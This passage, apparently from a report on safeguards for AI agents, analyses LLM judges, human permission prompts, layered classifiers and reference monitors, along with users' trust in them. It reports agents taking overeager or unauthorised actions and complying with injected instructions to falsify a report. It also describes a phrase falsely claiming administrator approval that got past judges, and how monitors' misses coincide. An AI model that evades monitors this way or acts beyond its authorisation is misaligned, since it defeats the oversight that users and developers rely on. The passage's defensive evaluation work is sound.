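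Ray tried the method on the 23 judges that had to pick out attackers' instructions. With a target miss rate of 5%, every judge had to block everything, probably because the sample was too small. Ray had only 35 attackers' instructions and used 18 of them to set the threshold. With 18 cases, the lowest bound that the method can give is 1/19, or 5.3%. A 5% guarantee needs at least 19 cases, so even a perfect judge would have had to block everything.

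At a target miss rate of 10%, the method gave usable thresholds, but they caused many false alarms. One judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1.0% of the attackers' instructions and blocked 78% of the ordinary requests. A larger sample would have allowed a threshold with a miss rate closer to 10% and fewer false alarms.

By the same arithmetic, no calibration of auto mode on Anthropic's 52 real overeager actions could guarantee a miss rate below 1/53, or 1.9%. A guarantee for a whole task is harder. Ray's basic method divides the acceptable risk by the number of steps, so keeping the total risk of a 100-step task below 5% requires a target of 0.05% per step and at least 1,999 labelled cases. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids the division, but the developer then needs a sample of complete tasks that resemble future ones.

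An attacker breaks the assumption on purpose. Ray added a fixed 16-token phrase (a token is a word or part of a word) claiming that an administrator had already approved the request. Ray hadn't tailored the phrase to any particular judge, but with each judge's threshold at 0.5, it raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges tested.

Ray also proves a bound that allows for such an attacker. If calibration keeps the total risk below δ for ordinary cases, and the attacker can raise the miss rate on any step by at most η, then the risk over H steps is at most δ + Hη. A developer can compensate for the attacker by calibrating to a stricter target, but this requires a proven upper limit on η. Experiments give only a lower limit, because the next attacker may find a more effective phrase. If a phrase can add 20 percentage points to the miss rate, the bound cannot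 guarantee a total risk below 5%, however strict the target.

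## Human approval and combinations of checks

Many agents ask a person for approval before they act. Claude Code originally let the model read files freely but asked the user to approve every edit, shell command and network request. The program enforces the pause, so none of these actions runs until the user answers, but the user may be busy, tired or unsure what the command does. Human approval is therefore a statistical check, and its miss rate and false-alarm rate depend on the person, the actions and the working conditions.

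### Approval rates

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. These figures don't show how often users approve harmful actions, because if 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, even a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all actions. Anthropic suspects that many users click by reflex, and notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. But a plan gives the user more to disagree with than a single command does, so the gap is only weak evidence of carelessness.

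Many users avoid the prompts. In the same August article, Anthropic reported that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode without prompts, where users can't stop a command before it runs.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Measuring how often people miss harmful actions requires knowing which actions are harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

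The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

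Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify a change to it. The testers also had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs, and they might have been more careful with their own company's database. But people who know they are being evaluated often try harder than usual. The choice of commands probably favoured the classifier, which Anthropic designed to recognise destructive commands. Its known weakness is judging what the user has agreed to, where a real user has the advantage.

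An independent study found a much lower miss rate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. The 34 participants who decided on every action individually blocked an average of 59.6% of those seven. Of these participants, 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling, but 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Many people would welcome that call, so some of the misses are disagreements about what counts as overreach. The prompts were also few and in plain language, which probably helped participants notice overreach.

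So there is no single human miss rate, any more than there is one for auto mode.

### Why people miss things

Part of the problem is habit, which also affects slower kinds of review. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. The approval rate for human-written changes fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals, and the study didn't measure code quality directly. Yu and colleagues think habit is the likelier explanation because the reviewers also commented less.

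Prompts can also leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. The command `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but runs whatever the script contains, so even a user who reads the prompt carefully can't tell what it will do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action.

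People who are careful about an agent's code may be less careful about its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than others.

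Reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily make people more attentive. Another group in Yan's study set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They saw about 11 prompts, compared with 18 in the group that decided on everything, but approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in that group. The comparison is rough because the two groups didn't see the same actions.

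### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic announced the result of its tester study on 7 August 2026, and a week later auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Later versions made it the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October, Anthropic said that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

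Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. As graded by a model, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the risk of the work.

For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. That advice is compatible with the 13.6% figure, because a person who examines one important change an hour works under better conditions than a tester on the fiftieth prompt. But the study didn't measure how well people do under those conditions.

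The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, written when auto mode first appeared in March, Willison (2026) was unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are "non-deterministic by nature". He wanted a sandbox by default, with fixed limits on files and network connections. After the August results, he decided to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

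It is sound to prefer a sandbox to a classifier, because a sandbox without network access stops an upload of private files whether or not any check identifies it as theft. This is a better reason than the classifier's randomness, since a classifier with no randomness would still have blind spots. But a sandbox can't check whether the actions it has to permit are appropriate.

### What two layers promise together

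A developer might put a person behind a classifier, or a second classifier behind the first, so that a harmful action gets through only if both miss it. Suppose the first layer misses 5% of harmful actions and the second misses 10%. Multiplying the rates gives 0.5%, but that is correct only if the misses are independent. In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

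The first layer misses 50 of 1,000 harmful actions, and the second misses 100. If the second layer misses 10% of the 50 that the first missed, 5 get through. If all 50 are among the 100 that the second layer misses, all 50 get through, and the second layer adds no protection. The two miss rates alone therefore guarantee only that the combined miss rate is at most 5%, the smaller of the two.

False alarms also accumulate, because either layer can block a harmless action. With false-alarm rates of 2% and 3%, the two layers together block between 3% and 5% of harmless actions.

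Misses tend to coincide because some cases are hard for everyone. A second classifier may have the same difficulty as the first with "she's back at the clinic she went to last spring". *SAGE* (2026), a framework for layered controls on generative AI, gives a bound for such common causes. If a shared weakness affects at most a fraction γ of harmful cases, and the layers miss independently in the rest, at rates of at most ε₁, ε₂ and so on, then

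P(all miss) ≤ γ + ε₁ × ε₂ × …

Suppose 1% of harmful messages are in a language that none of the layers can read. If two layers miss 5% and 10% of the other messages, the bound is 1.5%. A third layer that misses 10% lowers it to 1.05%, but adding more such layers cannot bring it below 1%.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks miss the same actions, using 560 agent actions that should be blocked. One check consisted of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. The patterns missed 13.4% of the actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% had 5.2% in common, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. Misses overlapped about as much between judges from different companies as between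 judges from the same company.

It is sensible to combine checks that work in different ways, but an added check also has to be good enough to help. The patterns missed 53% of a set of 87 cloud-computing actions they weren't written for. Even if it is fully independent, a layer like that misses about half of what its partner misses. When Yang added patterns for cloud systems, the pattern layer's miss rate fell, but the layer caught nothing that a stack of three judges would have let through. Yang's tests also didn't include an attacker who adapts to the checks. An attacker who knows the patterns can look for an action that gets past both layers.

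Anthropic's tester study contains enough information to work out a joint miss rate for a person and a classifier. Anthropic reported the totals and the two cells where the tester and auto mode disagreed, and the other two cells follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

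Auto mode alone missed 116 commands, or 11.0%. If the testers had also reviewed everything it allowed, 110 commands, or 10.4%, would still have got through. About 100 would have got through if the testers' misses had been independent of auto mode's. The number is higher because the testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it caught.

Auto mode has two layers against prompt injection. One model scans web pages, files and other tool output, and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent. The classifier then reviews the agent's actions without seeing that text. Anthropic argues that the layers compound, because text that misleads the scanning model never reaches the classifier. This removes one reason both layers might fail together, but both may still misjudge a request that looks ordinary. Anthropic's article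 doesn't report how often both layers miss the same attack.

### When a classifier passes cases to a person

Some checks can refer an action to a person as well as allow or block it. The measured miss rate can depend heavily on whether a referral counts as a catch. One of Yang's judges allowed 8 of the 560 harmful actions outright and referred another 47 to a human reviewer. Its miss rate is 1.4% if the reviewer stops all 47 and 9.8% if the reviewer stops none.

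The true miss rate depends on how well the reviewer does, and Yang's study didn't include a reviewer. If the reviewer stopped 59.6% of the 47 cases, the rate for individual deciders in Yan's study, the overall miss rate would be about 4.8%. If the reviewer stopped 13.6%, the testers' rate, it would be about 8.7%. Both calculations assume that the reviewer does as well on these cases as the people in those studies did on theirs. A developer who reports such a check should say how many harmful cases it passed on to the reviewer and what happened to them.

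### Enforced blocking on a statistical verdict

Software can enforce a classifier's verdict, but this doesn't make the verdict correct. For the assistant's personal-data rule, the developer can enforce that every email to an unapproved address goes to the classifier and is not sent if the classifier flags it or returns no verdict, for example after a crash.

The enforced part still affects the overall miss rate. If a share c of harmful actions reaches the classifier, and the classifier misses a share β of those, then

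share of harmful actions that get through = (1 − c) + cβ.

In Ji and colleagues' test of auto mode, c was 64% and β was 70%, so the overall miss rate was 81%. Sending every change to the classifier would raise c to 1 and remove the first term, but β would remain, however strictly the software applied the classifier's verdicts.

Yan's study includes a working example of this combination. A user sets a rule such as "never delete", and a program applies it to every tool the assistant tries to use. But the program relies on a language model to decide from a tool's description whether the tool deletes things. In a simulation with "never" rules, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools in a forbidden category and stopped 4% of the tools outside it. When Yan had the program ask the user about labels the model was unsure of, the share of forbidden tools that could pass without review fell only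 to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. Yan concludes that the labelling isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

A user who chooses "never delete" will probably expect that nothing will be deleted. The program is only guaranteed not to run a tool that the model has labelled as deleting something. Anthropic's "hard denies" in auto mode can be misread in a similar way. They are categories of action, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, that the classifier should refuse even when the user asks for them. The classifier has to recognise such an action before it can refuse it, and the name doesn't indicate how often it does.

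### Monitors and guardrails on the same tasks

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared enforced and statistical safeguards on the same 13 tasks. The agent had 12 tools. Some read web pages, files, emails and databases, which could contain an attacker's instructions. Others sent emails, changed files and settings, or set values on industrial equipment. A separate program checked whether each attack had achieved its goal, without using the safeguard's verdict.

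The four enforced safeguards were reference monitors of increasing strictness. The first only checked whether the tool was on an approved list. The second also made simple checks on the details of the request, such as the recipient, and the third checked those details more thoroughly. The fourth allowed only the actions that the user's task called for, and restricted what could leave the system after the agent had read confidential data.

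Aljumaily and colleagues first tested the monitors without a language model, on 33 variants of attacks that would work if nothing stopped them. The four monitors, from loosest to strictest, admitted 27, 18, 6 and 1 of the variants. All four are deterministic and enforce their rules exactly as written, but the rules differ in how much harm they permit. A buyer therefore learns very little from the claim "a deterministic policy engine checks every action" alone.

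The next test used two real open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and the larger Qwen2.5-7B, with 156 attacks per safeguard and model. The table gives the share of attacks in which the model proposed the attacker's action and the share in which the attacker's goal was achieved:

| Safeguard | 1.5B: proposed | 1.5B: achieved | 7B: proposed | 7B: achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
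| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Marked text plus a detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Monitor: approved tools | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Monitor: simple detail checks | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Monitor: thorough detail checks | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Monitor: strictest | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |
| Strictest monitor, marked text and detector | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the strictest monitor in place, the models still proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of cases, but the monitor let through only 2 and 12 of the 156 attacks. All 14 came from one task, in which the agent had permission to write a status report and the attack made the report false. The monitor could check whether the agent was allowed to write the report, but not whether the report was true. The payment assistant has the same weakness whenever it is allowed to email the landlord, because an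 email it is permitted to send can still contain false information.

The monitor's guarantee therefore covers which actions can happen, while the 1.3% and 7.7% depend on the models and the choice of tasks. The larger model did worse here because it more often followed the instruction to falsify the report. Both percentages would probably be higher in a set of tasks with more reports to write.

The simple and thorough detail checks performed almost equally well with the real models, although the simple checks had admitted 18 of the 33 variants and the thorough checks only 6. The models' attacks didn't vary their details in the ways the thorough checks were built to catch, so a test with a fixed set of attacks can miss a real difference between two monitors.

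The strictest monitor also helped the smaller model with its ordinary work. Without a monitor, that model took unauthorised actions in 40% of tasks that involved no attacker. The monitor raised its completion rate on those tasks from 50% to 71%. Adding the marked text and the detector stopped all the attacks but reduced the smaller model's completion rate to 44%. The larger model completed nearly all its tasks in all three cases.

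These results cover two small models and are weak evidence about the strongest current ones. Aljumaily and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves and gave the strictest monitor the same list of authorised actions that the judging program used. Sharing that list partly explains the monitor's low figures on most tasks.

### What was only simulated

Aljumaily and colleagues also ran simulations with an assumed formula in place of a real model. The formula made statistical safeguards weaker with every attempt, so a persistent attacker eventually got past every combination of them. Results from the real models contradicted this. Calculated over ten attempts, the attacker's success rate against marked text plus a detector was 38% with the smaller model and 0% with the larger one. With only a warning in the prompt, the rates were 91% and 85% respectively, much closer to the prediction. The attacks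 were fixed texts, so an attacker who worked specifically against the detector might do better.

The results on human approval come only from simulation. With no monitor, a fully compromised model that kept asking for approval got a severe action past the simulated reviewer in every episode. Making the reviewer immune to fatigue reduced this only to 93% of episodes, because even a reviewer who rarely makes mistakes will eventually approve a severe action if the model can ask often enough. The rate fell to 17% when the software enforced a limit by denying every request after the first in an episode. With the strictest monitor, there were no severe actions, and human review reduced the remaining minor harm.

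The simulated reviewer initially caught 90% of violations. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% even early in their sessions, so a real reviewer without a monitor could do considerably worse than the simulated one.

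## How users decide how far to trust a safeguard

The user of the email and payment assistant has to decide how closely to watch it. Reading every email before it goes out would catch most of what the personal-data classifier misses, but would remove much of the benefit of having an assistant. Few users can inspect the code or the test results, so most rely on the developer's description, the product's name and their experience with the assistant so far.

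### Trust calibration

Psychologists studied how people rely on automation in aircraft, ships and factories long before AI agents existed. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) defines misuse as over-reliance on automation, which can make people monitor it badly, and disuse as under-reliance, which means rejecting a system that would have helped. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

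Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, since a person can trust a system but not have time to use it. Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do.

Users of a product with several safeguards need a separate level of trust for each one. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for the extent to which a person trusts each of a system's functions separately. A user who trusts every part of the assistant equally will trust the $500 cap too little or the personal-data classifier too much. For example, a user who has seen the cap stop a $600 transfer may conclude that the assistant is also careful with medical details.

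Lee and See also distinguish the kinds of information that trust can rest on, including a system's performance so far and the process by which it works. The cap's process is a good reason to trust it, because the program adds up the day's transfers before each payment. The classifier's process gives no such assurance, so users have to judge it by its measured performance. A user who knows only that nothing has gone wrong in 100 uses of each has the same evidence about both.

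### How experiments measure reliance

The most informative experiments include some advice that is wrong and record what people do with it. This gives two rates:

- over-reliance = P(person accepts the advice | the advice is wrong)
- under-reliance = P(person rejects the advice | the advice is right)

The rates of over-reliance and under-reliance resemble a classifier's miss rate and false-alarm rate. Anthropic's study of professional testers and Yan's experiment both measured over-reliance by recording how often people approved dangerous or unrequested actions.

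Many other experiments report only how often people follow advice, which can hide both over-reliance and under-reliance. For example, two people might each receive 20 pieces of advice, 16 of them right. The first accepts the 16 right pieces and rejects the rest. The second accepts 12 of the right pieces and all four wrong ones. Both follow the advice 16 times, but the second person accepts all of the wrong advice (100% over-reliance) and rejects a quarter of the right advice (25% under-reliance).

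Well-calibrated users may follow advice more often than it is right. If advice on yes-or-no questions is right 80% of the time and a person can't tell when, always following it gives 80% correct answers. Following it in a random 80% of cases and doing the opposite in the rest gives only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. For a safeguard, how much extra checking is sensible depends on how much harm a miss would do as well as how likely it is. A 4% miss rate may be acceptable for phone numbers but too high for medical records.

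### Stated accuracy and experience

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested whether a model's stated accuracy affects how far people trust it, and whether it still does after they see how the model performs. In the first experiment, 1,994 people recruited online predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. In each of 40 tasks, they made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some received no accuracy figure for the model, and others read that it was right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time. Everyone saw the same model predictions. Halfway through, a screen showed people their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

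Before that screen, the stated figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it. After the screen, it accounted for 1.4%. People given no figure behaved much like those told 60% or 70%, and followed the model less than those told 90% or 95%. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

Two further experiments varied how well participants saw the model perform. In the first, with 757 new participants, a stated accuracy of 90% rather than 60% still increased reliance after people saw the model get everything right, but not detectably after they saw it score 55%. The last experiment, with 1,042 people, compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%. The observed score affected reliance at both levels, and the wider gap between the stated figures made a difference even after people saw a score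 of 55%. So poor results weaken the effect of an accuracy claim but don't necessarily remove it.

The participants were making low-stakes guesses about strangers, and they received a reliable score, which users of a safeguard rarely get. If the assistant tells a plumber about the user's medical appointment, the plumber may never mention it, and the user will keep believing that the classifier works. With so little feedback, the developer's stated figure may influence users' trust for longer than it did in the experiment.

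The mistakes users do see can also mislead them. Yin and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperformed human forecasters. Another experiment found that failures affect trust more than successes do. The assistant's visible mistakes are mostly false alarms, such as when the classifier holds up a lunch invitation. A few in the first week could lead a user to turn the classifier off, although false alarms give almost no information about how much private data it misses. Even a correct block can look like a fault, for example when the cap stops a rent payment.

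A long run without visible trouble increases users' trust. Suppose one email in 500 leaks personal data. The chance of no leak in 200 emails is 0.998²⁰⁰, or 67%, so about two users in three would have a clean record at that point even if they noticed every leak. By the 3/n rule, such a record shows only that the leak rate is probably below 1.5%.

Parasuraman and Riley list the reliability and consistency of automation among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. Lee and See describe an experiment in which the automation's reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a complacency scale noticed 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers noticed only 18.7%. Even the high scorers, who surprisingly did better, missed nearly half. This result and the rising approval rates that Yu and colleagues found among code reviewers suggest that a user who starts out checking carefully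 may not continue.

### Extending a protection to harms it doesn't cover

People credit private browsing with several protections it doesn't provide. When a user closes a private window, the browser deletes the browsing history and cookies from the device. Websites, employers and internet providers can still record what the user does. Even Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, once recommended the mode to people who didn't want federal and state authorities to track them.

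Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Your Secrets Are Safe*, showed 460 people one of 13 explanations of private mode in a fictional browser. Twelve came from real browsers, and the thirteenth was a deliberately vague control text about privacy and safety. The participants then answered questions about 20 situations. About 95% knew that the history menu wouldn't list the pages they had visited. But many also believed in protections that private mode doesn't provide:

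| Mistaken belief about private mode | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Google can't link searches to a user who is logged in | 56.3% |
| Websites can't estimate the user's location | 40.2% |
| An employer can't track browsing on its own network | 37.0% |
| It protects better against viruses | 27.1% |
| The government can't track browsing | 22.6% |
| The internet provider can't track browsing | 22.0% |

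One participant had tested private mode by using it to search for something on Google. When the search didn't come up again as a suggestion, she took this as proof that Google hadn't kept it. Her test could detect only what the browser had stored, and Google had probably recorded the search anyway.

Only two texts, a then-current one and an older one from desktop Chrome, significantly improved people's overall scores. Both listed who could still see the user's activity. Their readers answered an average of 11.1 and 11.3 of 14 questions correctly, compared with 10.4 for readers of the control text, so the gain was less than one question.

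Naming a particular observer had a larger effect on questions about that observer. The desktop text of the browser Brave included a warning that private tabs don't hide browsing from an employer. Only 13.5% of its readers thought that they did, compared with 40.5% of those who read the control text and 50.0% of those who read Brave's short mobile text, which had no such warning. Firefox's mobile text offered protection from tracking without explaining who might be doing the tracking. Of its readers, 42.9% thought that the government couldn't track them, compared with 8.6% for Firefox's longer desktop text. (About 35 people read each text, so the individual percentages are rough.)

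Users can also apply a warning too broadly. Firefox's desktop text included a correct warning that downloaded files remain on the computer, but 77.1% of its readers wrongly believed that the browser's list of downloads would remain too, compared with 32.4% of those who read the control text.

The padlock in a browser's address bar caused a similar misunderstanding. It showed that the connection to the website was encrypted, so somebody on the same network couldn't read the traffic, but it didn't show whether the website's owner was honest. Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers*, surveyed 1,880 people for Google and found that 89% had misconceptions about the icon. Fraudsters can encrypt their connections as easily as banks can. TechRadar's *Chrome is ditching its browser security warning* quotes Google as saying that nearly all phishing sites display the lock,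 so it doesn't help users tell them from real ones.

The misunderstanding may have affected fewer decisions than the 89% suggests, because only 23% to 44% of respondents mentioned the padlock when judging whether a site was trustworthy. Google announced that it would replace the lock in September 2023 with a more neutral "tune" icon, according to Dark Reading's *Google Chrome Drops Browser Lock Icon*. A neutral icon avoids the false reassurance, but it doesn't explain what encryption protects.

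Descriptions of differential privacy have the same problem, although the method comes with a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise to data or results so that published statistics come out nearly the same whether or not any one person's data is included. In the local version, the user's device adds the noise, so the organisation never receives the true data. In the central version, the organisation holds the true data and adds noise only to what it publishes, so a hacker who breaks into its database can read the true data.

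Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, collected 76 public descriptions of differential privacy and found that most did not distinguish between its two versions. They condensed the descriptions into six typical ones and surveyed 1,208 people, most of whom read one of the six while a control group read none. Participants imagined sharing their salary or medical records, then judged whether the data could get out in various ways.

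Every description raised people's expectations of at least one protection. The most effective contained the claim that "individuals incur almost no risk by joining the dataset". Compared with the control group, people who read it had 2.58 times the odds of thinking a hacker couldn't learn their data. The odds were 2.27 times as high for thinking the data couldn't be disclosed to another organisation, and 1.86 times as high for thinking it couldn't be disclosed to the police under a court order. All three beliefs are correct for the local version, but the same description can mislead users of a typical central one, where they are wrong because only the published charts and statistics are protected.

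Cummings and colleagues recommend telling people directly which kinds of disclosure a system prevents and which it doesn't. In later work that supports this, an overlapping group reported that privacy labels improved people's understanding of where their information could go, and that adding an explanation of the process increased their trust (Nanayakkara 2023).

A user of the payment assistant would make the same kind of mistake if they heard that no recipient can get more than $500 a day and concluded that the assistant can't pay a fraudster. Repeating that the cap never fails would reinforce the mistake, but a sentence about fraudulent recipients might correct it.

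### Treating a low error rate as zero

A person can also understand what a safeguard is for and still expect it to work every time. This error is easy to make with driver-assistance systems because they handle most of a journey well. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US car insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five systems that steer and control speed. All five required the driver to stay attentive, and none worked reliably in every situation. Participants saw only the systems' names, with no car maker or description.

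According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of those asked about "Autopilot" thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for the other names, such as "Traffic Jam Assist" and "Super Cruise". Six percent thought they could nap with Autopilot on, and 3% thought so of the other systems. Owners know more about their cars than the name, so the survey doesn't show how they drive. But a substantial minority misunderstood even the less suggestive names, so drivers need more than a modest name to understand that they have to keep watching.

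Information shown at the moment of use also has limits. In a second study, IIHS showed 80 people videos of a Mercedes-Benz dashboard and asked whether the assistance features were working. Most of those without training struggled to tell when the lane-centring feature was inactive. A brief introduction to the icons helped many people notice this, but they often still couldn't explain why it had happened. A driver who doesn't know why will find it hard to predict when it will happen again. Similarly, the assistant's user would find it hard to predict the personal-data check's misses if an icon showed only that the check was on, and not which messages it tends to miss.

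A list of uncovered harms wouldn't correct this error, because the failure happens inside the area that the system is supposed to cover. People need some idea of how often it fails. Differential privacy is a useful test case because its strength is a number, ε (epsilon), which limits how much one person's data can change the results. If D and D′ are two databases that differ in one person's entry, then for any set S of possible results,

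P(result in S, from D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, from D′).

An organisation can truthfully claim to use differential privacy whether it sets the privacy parameter ε to 0.5 or 5. With ε = 0.5, one person's data can make a result at most 1.65 times as likely. With ε = 5, the limit is 148 times, and the protection can be very weak.

Hardly any member of the public could make use of the formula. Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, therefore translated ε into frequencies. Suppose a company publishes a noisy count of the employees who gave their manager a bad review. The manager knows everybody's answer except one, and guesses that one from whichever true count is closer to the published figure. For a standard way of adding noise with ε = 0.5, the explanation would read roughly as follows:

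- If you don't take part, 39 out of 100 possible reports will lead your manager to believe that you gave a bad review.
- If you take part and give a bad review, 61 out of 100 will.

With ε = 5, the numbers would be 4 and 96, and most employees would see at once that the noise hardly protects them.

In a survey of 963 people, those who read such frequencies, with or without a diagram, understood the risk better than those who saw examples of possible reports. People who saw the examples also felt less well informed than those who read a plain description of the situation with no privacy protection. None of the explanations, even those that improved understanding, made people feel that they understood the protection much better. A developer who tests a description should therefore ask users what could go wrong, as well as whether they find the description clear.

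Nanayakkara and colleagues found that people were much more willing to share their data when the explanation included information about ε than when it didn't, although developers may worry that admitting to a risk will put users off. People were less willing to share when the protection was weaker, so they were using the number to decide and weren't just reassured by it.

Experts disagree about whether to show ε to the public. *We Need a Standard* (2025) asked specialists what a privacy label for differential privacy should contain. For a general audience, four considered ε very important, four somewhat important and two not important, mainly because it is so technical. They agreed more about the "unit of privacy", what the guarantee protects, such as all of a person's data or a single record. The disagreement may be partly about format, because "ε = 0.5" and "61 out of 100 reports" can describe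 the same protection.

### "Low risk" and "no risk"

None of the experiments above compared people told that a safeguard was enforced with people told that the same safeguard was best-effort. Cummings and colleagues came closest in their first survey, where they told 1,216 participants that the risk of a particular disclosure was high, low or absent and asked whether they would share their data.

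Among people who cared about keeping their data from the organisation collecting it, "low risk" multiplied the odds of sharing by 1.63 and "no risk" by 1.61, compared with "high risk". For disclosure to the police or to another organisation, "no risk" roughly doubled the odds among people who cared about it, but "low risk" was no better than "high risk". Cummings and colleagues suggest that people tolerate some risk of disclosure to recipients that seem appropriate, but want no risk of disclosure to those that don't.

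In all three cases, people responded to a low risk much as they did to one of the extremes. This can be rational, since a person may have a firm limit and "low" could mean anything from one in ten to one in a million. Still, the second pattern gives companies a commercial reason to write "never" about a safeguard that only usually works. The assistant's personal-data rule concerns this kind of disclosure.

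The survey varied the size of the risk but not how the protection works, so it can't show whether people understand the difference between an enforced rule and a statistical check. Yan's 2026 experiment with permission settings doesn't show this either, because it compared two ways of giving an agent permission rather than two descriptions of one safeguard.

In a direct test, experimenters could give everyone the same assistant and vary only the explanation of its safeguards. One group would read that the assistant is "protected by a spending limit and a privacy filter". Another would read that software blocks any transfer above the daily limit, whoever the recipient is, and that the filter misses about 4 in 100 messages containing personal data. The experimenters would then include a $400 payment to a fraudster, within the limit, and an email that mentions the user's clinic. If the second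 explanation works, the people who read it should stop the payment and the email more often, without spending more time on transfers that the limit would block anyway.

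## Why fluent output is poor evidence of safety

Users also judge the payment assistant by how well it writes. Suppose it reports: "I've paid your landlord $450, which is within your daily limit, and I checked that my email to the plumber contains no personal details." This message would be just as clear and specific if the payment had failed and the email had mentioned the user's diagnosis.

A language model writes convincing detail easily whether it is right or wrong, so its fluency is much weaker evidence of knowledge than a person's. Someone who can explain a tax rule at length without hesitating or contradicting themselves has usually studied it, because convincing detail is hard for people to make up. Readers still treat a model's fluency as a clue, though. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites psychological research in which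 people found explanations compelling even when they had little content. Superficial features had more influence on people who were short of time or background knowledge.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) suggests two reasons why models sound surer than they should. Developers train models partly on people's choices between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model also writes its explanation after it has given an answer, and because each new word has to fit the text so far, the explanation tends to support that answer. Steyvers and colleagues tested neither hypothesis.

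### Model confidence and human confidence

When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each option a probability, and answers with a high probability are right more often. Readers don't normally see these probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues compared them with the confidence of people who read only the model's text. In their first experiment, 122 people read explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

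One measure was how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

AUC = P(confidence in a random right answer > confidence in a random wrong answer).

Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and the people scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only slightly better than guessing.

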